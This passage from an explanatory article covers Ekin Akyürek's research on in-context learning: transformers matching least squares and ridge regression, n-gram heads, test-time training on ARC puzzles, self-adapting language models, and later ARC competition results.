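The other method is ridge regression, which finds the best weights under such a penalty directly. This requires inverting a matrix, but the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the inverse one example at a time. For the first example,

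(λI + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = I/λ − xxᵀ / (λ(λ + x · x))

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the result by xy gives the weights. One such update also takes a fixed number of layers, but the hidden size is O(d²) because the matrix has d² entries. In both cases, more steps need more layers.

Testing which method a trained transformer resembles requires problems on which the methods give different predictions. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5, and the task is to predict y at (3, 1). Many weight vectors fit the example perfectly, including (1, 2), which predicts 5 at the new point, and (5, 0), which predicts 15. By convention, ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, uses the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

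| Method | Weights | Prediction at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero, α = 0.05, no penalty | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 4.17 |
| Least squares with the smallest weights | (1, 2) | 5 |

### What the trained transformers did

With noise-free data, a large transformer closely matched least squares, including its preference for small weights when there were too few examples to determine them. With noisy data, it matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty at every noise level tested. That penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights.

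Smaller transformers matched different algorithms. With one layer, the closest match was a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. With two to four layers it was ridge regression, and with eight or more it was least squares.

Different calculations can give the same answer, so matching predictions don't prove that the transformer uses the same procedure. Akyürek and his coauthors trained small networks, called probes, to read the moment vector and the least-squares weights from the transformer's activations. The moment vector is the sum of each x multiplied by its y, which is (5, 10) in the example above. The probes could recover the moment vector from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the order one would expect if the transformer used the moment vector to calculate the weights.

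This evidence about the mechanism is the weakest of the three kinds, and the authors call it preliminary. Both gradient descent and ridge regression use the moment vector, so finding it doesn't distinguish between them. A probe can find information that the transformer never uses. The best probes were also nonlinear, whereas the constructions in the proofs store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. With a hidden size of only 16, the trained transformers still came close to ridge regression on problems with eight inputs. A hidden size of 16 is too small to hold the 64-entry matrix in the second proof, so the transformers had probably learned a different procedure from the ones in the proofs.

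### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made a bolder claim in the title of a paper from the same winter, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi challenged this line of work in 2023. They pointed out that the supporting experiments trained transformers specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models develop this ability by training on ordinary text. The parameters in the proofs also look different from those of real language models.

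Their own tests on Meta's LLaMA-7B found that learning from examples in the input and fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's predictions in different ways. The order of the examples also affected the two methods differently. Rearranging the examples can change a language model's answer when they are in the input, but it doesn't change the result of gradient descent on all of them at once.

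This is a strong objection to the claim that language models in general learn in context by gradient descent. It is weaker against Akyürek and colleagues, who proposed only that *some* in-context learning uses familiar algorithms, and whose deeper transformers matched least squares much more closely than they matched a gradient step. In later work on linear regression, Deqing Fu and colleagues found that a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer much faster than gradient descent would allow, at a rate closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error.

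A more general reply came in 2025 from Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google, who showed that the effect of the input examples can be written as a temporary change to the parameters. Let a be what a layer with weights W receives without the examples, and a + Δ what it receives with them. Then

W(a + Δ) = (W + WΔaᵀ / (a · a)) a

So the examples have the same effect on the layer's output as adding a simple matrix to W. But this is true of any context, including a useless one, so the equation alone doesn't show that the change, like gradient descent, reduces the error on the examples.

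Linear regression is also very different from language, where a model has to work out rules as well as numbers. Akyürek's next study of in-context learning used formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules. They are closer to text than linear regression is, but still simple enough to analyse.

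## The doctoral thesis and test-time training

Akyürek's doctoral thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (2025), examines when in-context learning works, which algorithms produce it, and how to improve on it. It includes the linear-regression study and the work on prompting for compositional parsing. It also includes a study in which in-context learning often fails, another that traces in-context learning to simple counting, and a method called *test-time training*, which temporarily updates a model's parameters on data built from the test input before the model answers.

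### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Akyürek was fourth of nine authors on *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks that language models could already do and changed an assumption in each. In one task, a Python-like language numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops swap places at the start of a chess game. The way to solve each task stays the same, so a model that has learned a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions.

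The clearest results are for addition. In base 9, you carry at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 36 is 62, not 61. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% of the time in base 9. Without that instruction, the scores were 100% and 23.4%. GPT-4 could mostly handle the basics of base 9, since it correctly gave the next number after a given one in 90% of cases.

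GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%). Bases 8 and 16 are further from 10 but more common, which suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on what it had often seen in training. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 also did worse on the changed tasks, with few exceptions.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some changed tasks may simply be harder. A musician asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The models also usually beat chance on the changed tasks, so the authors treat reasoning and reciting as a matter of degree.

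With 16 worked examples in the input, GPT-4's score rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. The paper emphasizes the gap that remained in base 9, but the examples had closed most of it. All four models date from early 2023 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Counting in unfamiliar languages

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, studied how a model picks up new rules from examples. They generated random formal languages, each from a small machine with 4 to 12 states. In each state, the machine can produce only certain symbols, and each symbol moves it to another state. The model receives 10 to 20 strings from one machine and must predict each next symbol. The test languages are all new, so the model can't have memorized them.

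Transformers learned this from less data than the nine other kinds of network. They seem to do it largely with *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive symbols. For example, one can guess what follows "ab" by counting what followed it earlier in the input. If "c" followed it three times and "d" once, the predicted probabilities are 0.75 for "c" and 0.25 for "d".

A transformer draws on earlier parts of its input through units called attention heads. In an eight-layer transformer, heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous symbol, which together gave later layers access to the last two symbols. A head in layer 5 then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the same pair. Akyürek and his coauthors call this kind of head an *n-gram head*.

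The predictions also fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), a 12-layer transformer was 0.21 away from a model that counts three-symbol runs and 0.36 away from the true probabilities of the language. So the transformer used a simpler method that usually gives a valid next symbol, rather than inferring the machine that generated the strings.

Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads directly into networks. This raised the share of valid predictions from GLA, an alternative to the standard transformer, from 52.6% to 94.6%, slightly above the ordinary transformer's 92.6%. The heads also helped with real text. The next table compares models with 340 million parameters by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

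| Network | Ordinary | With n-gram heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

The transformer gained most, which is a little surprising because it can form such heads by itself. The authors suggest that models of this size don't learn to form them well enough from ordinary text. They didn't test larger language models, where the gain might be smaller.

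### Test-time training, step by step

N-gram heads improve in-context learning but leave the parameters fixed while the model answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) also changed the parameters. The general idea of test-time training goes back to the early 1990s, and other researchers had applied it to image classifiers in 2020. The paper's new contribution was to combine it with in-context learning in a language model.

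Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same unstated rule. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-4o solved 9% of the public validation puzzles.

Take an invented puzzle with three demonstrations, A, B and C, in which coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. The model reads grids as digits, with one digit per colour. Here 0 is an empty cell and a slash starts a new row:

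| Version of demonstration A | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 3 0 |
| Turned 90° clockwise | 5 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Colours changed | 0 7 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 7 0 |

The method then works as follows:

1. A program holds out each demonstration in turn. This gives three practice puzzles: predict C's output from A and B, B's from A and C, and A's from B and C.
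2. The program makes more practice puzzles by flipping, rotating and recolouring all the grids in a puzzle together, and by reordering the demonstrations. In the rotated version above, the cells slide left instead of falling, but the puzzle is still consistent. The authors capped the total at 250 practice puzzles.
3. Gradient descent trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on these practice puzzles.
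4. The updated model solves the real puzzle several times, in its original form and in flipped and rotated copies. The program turns each answer back to the original orientation.
5. The answers go through two rounds of voting, first within each orientation and then across all of them. The two most frequent answers become the two attempts.
6. The program discards the adapter, and the next puzzle starts from the original model.

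The adapter uses a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a matrix of parameters W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Apart from a scaling factor,

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The authors used a rank of 128, so B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, and together they contain about 1 million numbers. Only the numbers in A and B change during training.

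### Results

Most of the experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 80 of the validation puzzles. The paper reports that test-time training raised accuracy from 5% to 29%, the source of the "sixfold" improvement in MIT's article on the work. However, the 29 appears to be a count of puzzles rather than a percentage. The paper describes a loss of 16 puzzles as a 55% drop, which is correct only if the full method solved 29 puzzles, or 36% of the 80. If the 5 is also a count, the improvement is still about sixfold.

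Without the flips, rotations and recolourings, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles. It solved 11 fewer when trained on each input-output pair without the other demonstrations as context, and 7 fewer when it used a single adapter for all the puzzles instead of one for each.

The final tests used models with 8 billion parameters and all 400 public validation puzzles. Some tests also used parts of BARC, another team's system, which has its own fine-tuned model and a program-synthesis component. This component searches for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations, then runs it on the new grid.

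| System | Score |
|---|---|
| The authors' fine-tuned model | 18.3% |
| The same model with test-time training | 47.1% |
| BARC's fine-tuned model with test-time training | 53.0% |
| The 53.0% system combined with BARC's program synthesis | 61.9% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 82.8% |

The larger model's score rose to about 2.6 times its original value, not six times. Unlike the scores on the 80 puzzles, these scores include partial credit for puzzles with more than one test grid. The paper gives the best result as 61.9% in the text and 62.8% in its table.

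That system scored only 47.5% on ARC's semi-private puzzles, which are a better test because the researchers couldn't see them. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on the 80 validation puzzles, and that Llama's training data may have included the public puzzles.

The method also worked on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks that include matching brackets and recommending films. With ten examples of each task, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Training on the same examples one at a time reached only 51.5%, so most of the gain came from including the other examples in the input during training.

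Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 tasks and fell by at least two points on two. Bracket matching was among the tasks that gained 20 to 50 points, while accuracy in evaluating logical expressions such as "true and not false" fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and his coauthors suspect that the method suits tasks with regular patterns better than those that need step-by-step calculation, but they regard the reason as an open question.

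### What the method needs

Before test-time training on ARC, Akyürek and his co-authors fine-tuned the model on many synthetic puzzles. They generated these with existing programs that produce new versions of ARC's 400 training puzzles, and with 6,426 more programs written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The extra programs may not have helped, because a model fine-tuned without them did better after test-time training. The ARC results show a model adapting to a new puzzle of a kind it has practised at length, which is a smaller achievement than learning an unfamiliar skill from three examples.

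ARC also has convenient symmetries. Rotating a whole puzzle gives another valid one, but there is no equally simple operation for a question about films. The researchers used neither synthetic fine-tuning nor flips and rotations on BIG-Bench Hard, so the smaller gain of 7.3 points there is probably a better guide to what the method adds by itself.

Training and prediction took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly seven minutes each. Akyürek told MIT that a model which normally answers in under a minute might need five or ten minutes with this method. "We wouldn't want to do this for all user queries," he said, but he thought it useful for very hard tasks, including some that a model might not solve otherwise. He also stressed that training very few parameters can be enough for a large improvement, which matters for practical use.

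In the same article, Akyürek called test-time training "genuine learning", which he said models can't do on their own after release. But the skills learned through his method don't last, because the program discards each adapter after use and the model has to be trained again if it is given the same puzzle.

### Models that write their own training data

The next project made the changes permanent. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to determine how to update itself. Akyürek was the fourth of six authors, and Zweiger and Pari had worked with him on test-time training.

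Given new material, the model writes a *self-edit*, which contains training data or instructions for training. A program fine-tunes the model using the self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edits that improved its score.

In one experiment, the model had to absorb a passage of text and later answer questions without seeing it. The self-edits were lists of the passage's implications, an idea taken from Deductive Closure Training. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave these results:

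| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's implications after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After reinforcement learning, the small model wrote training data for itself that was about as good as GPT-4.1's.

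In the other experiment, which used ARC, the model itself chose the flips, rotations and training settings, which were chosen by hand in the earlier paper. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the hand-chosen settings could solve, because most ARC puzzles are too hard for a small model without ARC training. This again shows how much the earlier results depended on the synthetic puzzles.

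As the model learned more passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier ones, and Zweiger and colleagues had not built in any protection against this. Testing one self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds, and the reinforcement learning needed questions with known answers for every passage.

### ARC since 2024

Test-time training became a standard part of ARC competition entries, though not only because of Akyürek's paper. A team called the ARChitects had independently used it in their winning entry for the 2024 competition. A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. The previous year's methods scored in the low single digits on it, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

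The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and added much more synthetic data. It scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to the organizers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). MindsAI came third with 12.64%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes MindsAI's entry as fine-tuning on each task plus voting across altered copies, the same combination as in Akyürek's paper.

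Test-time training can work without a language model. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated the original puzzles as images. The team included Andreas and Linlu Qiu, another of Akyürek's co-authors. Their network had only 18 million parameters and had trained only on ARC-style puzzles, yet it scored 54.5% with about 70 seconds of test-time training per puzzle. Several such networks together scored 60.4%. Akyürek's best result without program synthesis was 53.0%, from a model over 400 times as large.

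More training at test time also helps. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) increased it about twentyfold for two small networks, and the scores rose in every comparison, typically by five or six points. The time needed for 400 puzzles on one graphics processor rose from 10–18 hours to 149–198 hours. They also found that earlier training on ARC puzzles matters much more for some networks than for others. Without it, the image-based network's best score fell from 40.0% to 35.5%, and the other network's fell from 37.5% to 19.6%.

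By the end of 2026, AI systems had largely solved ARC-AGI-2. Four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles in that year's competition, and the best reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal credits the year's progress to test-time adaptation and symbolic reasoning.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments in which the system has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard test setup lets a model carry its own notes forward, so it can adapt through its input without changing its parameters. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% using a special setup for OpenAI's models.
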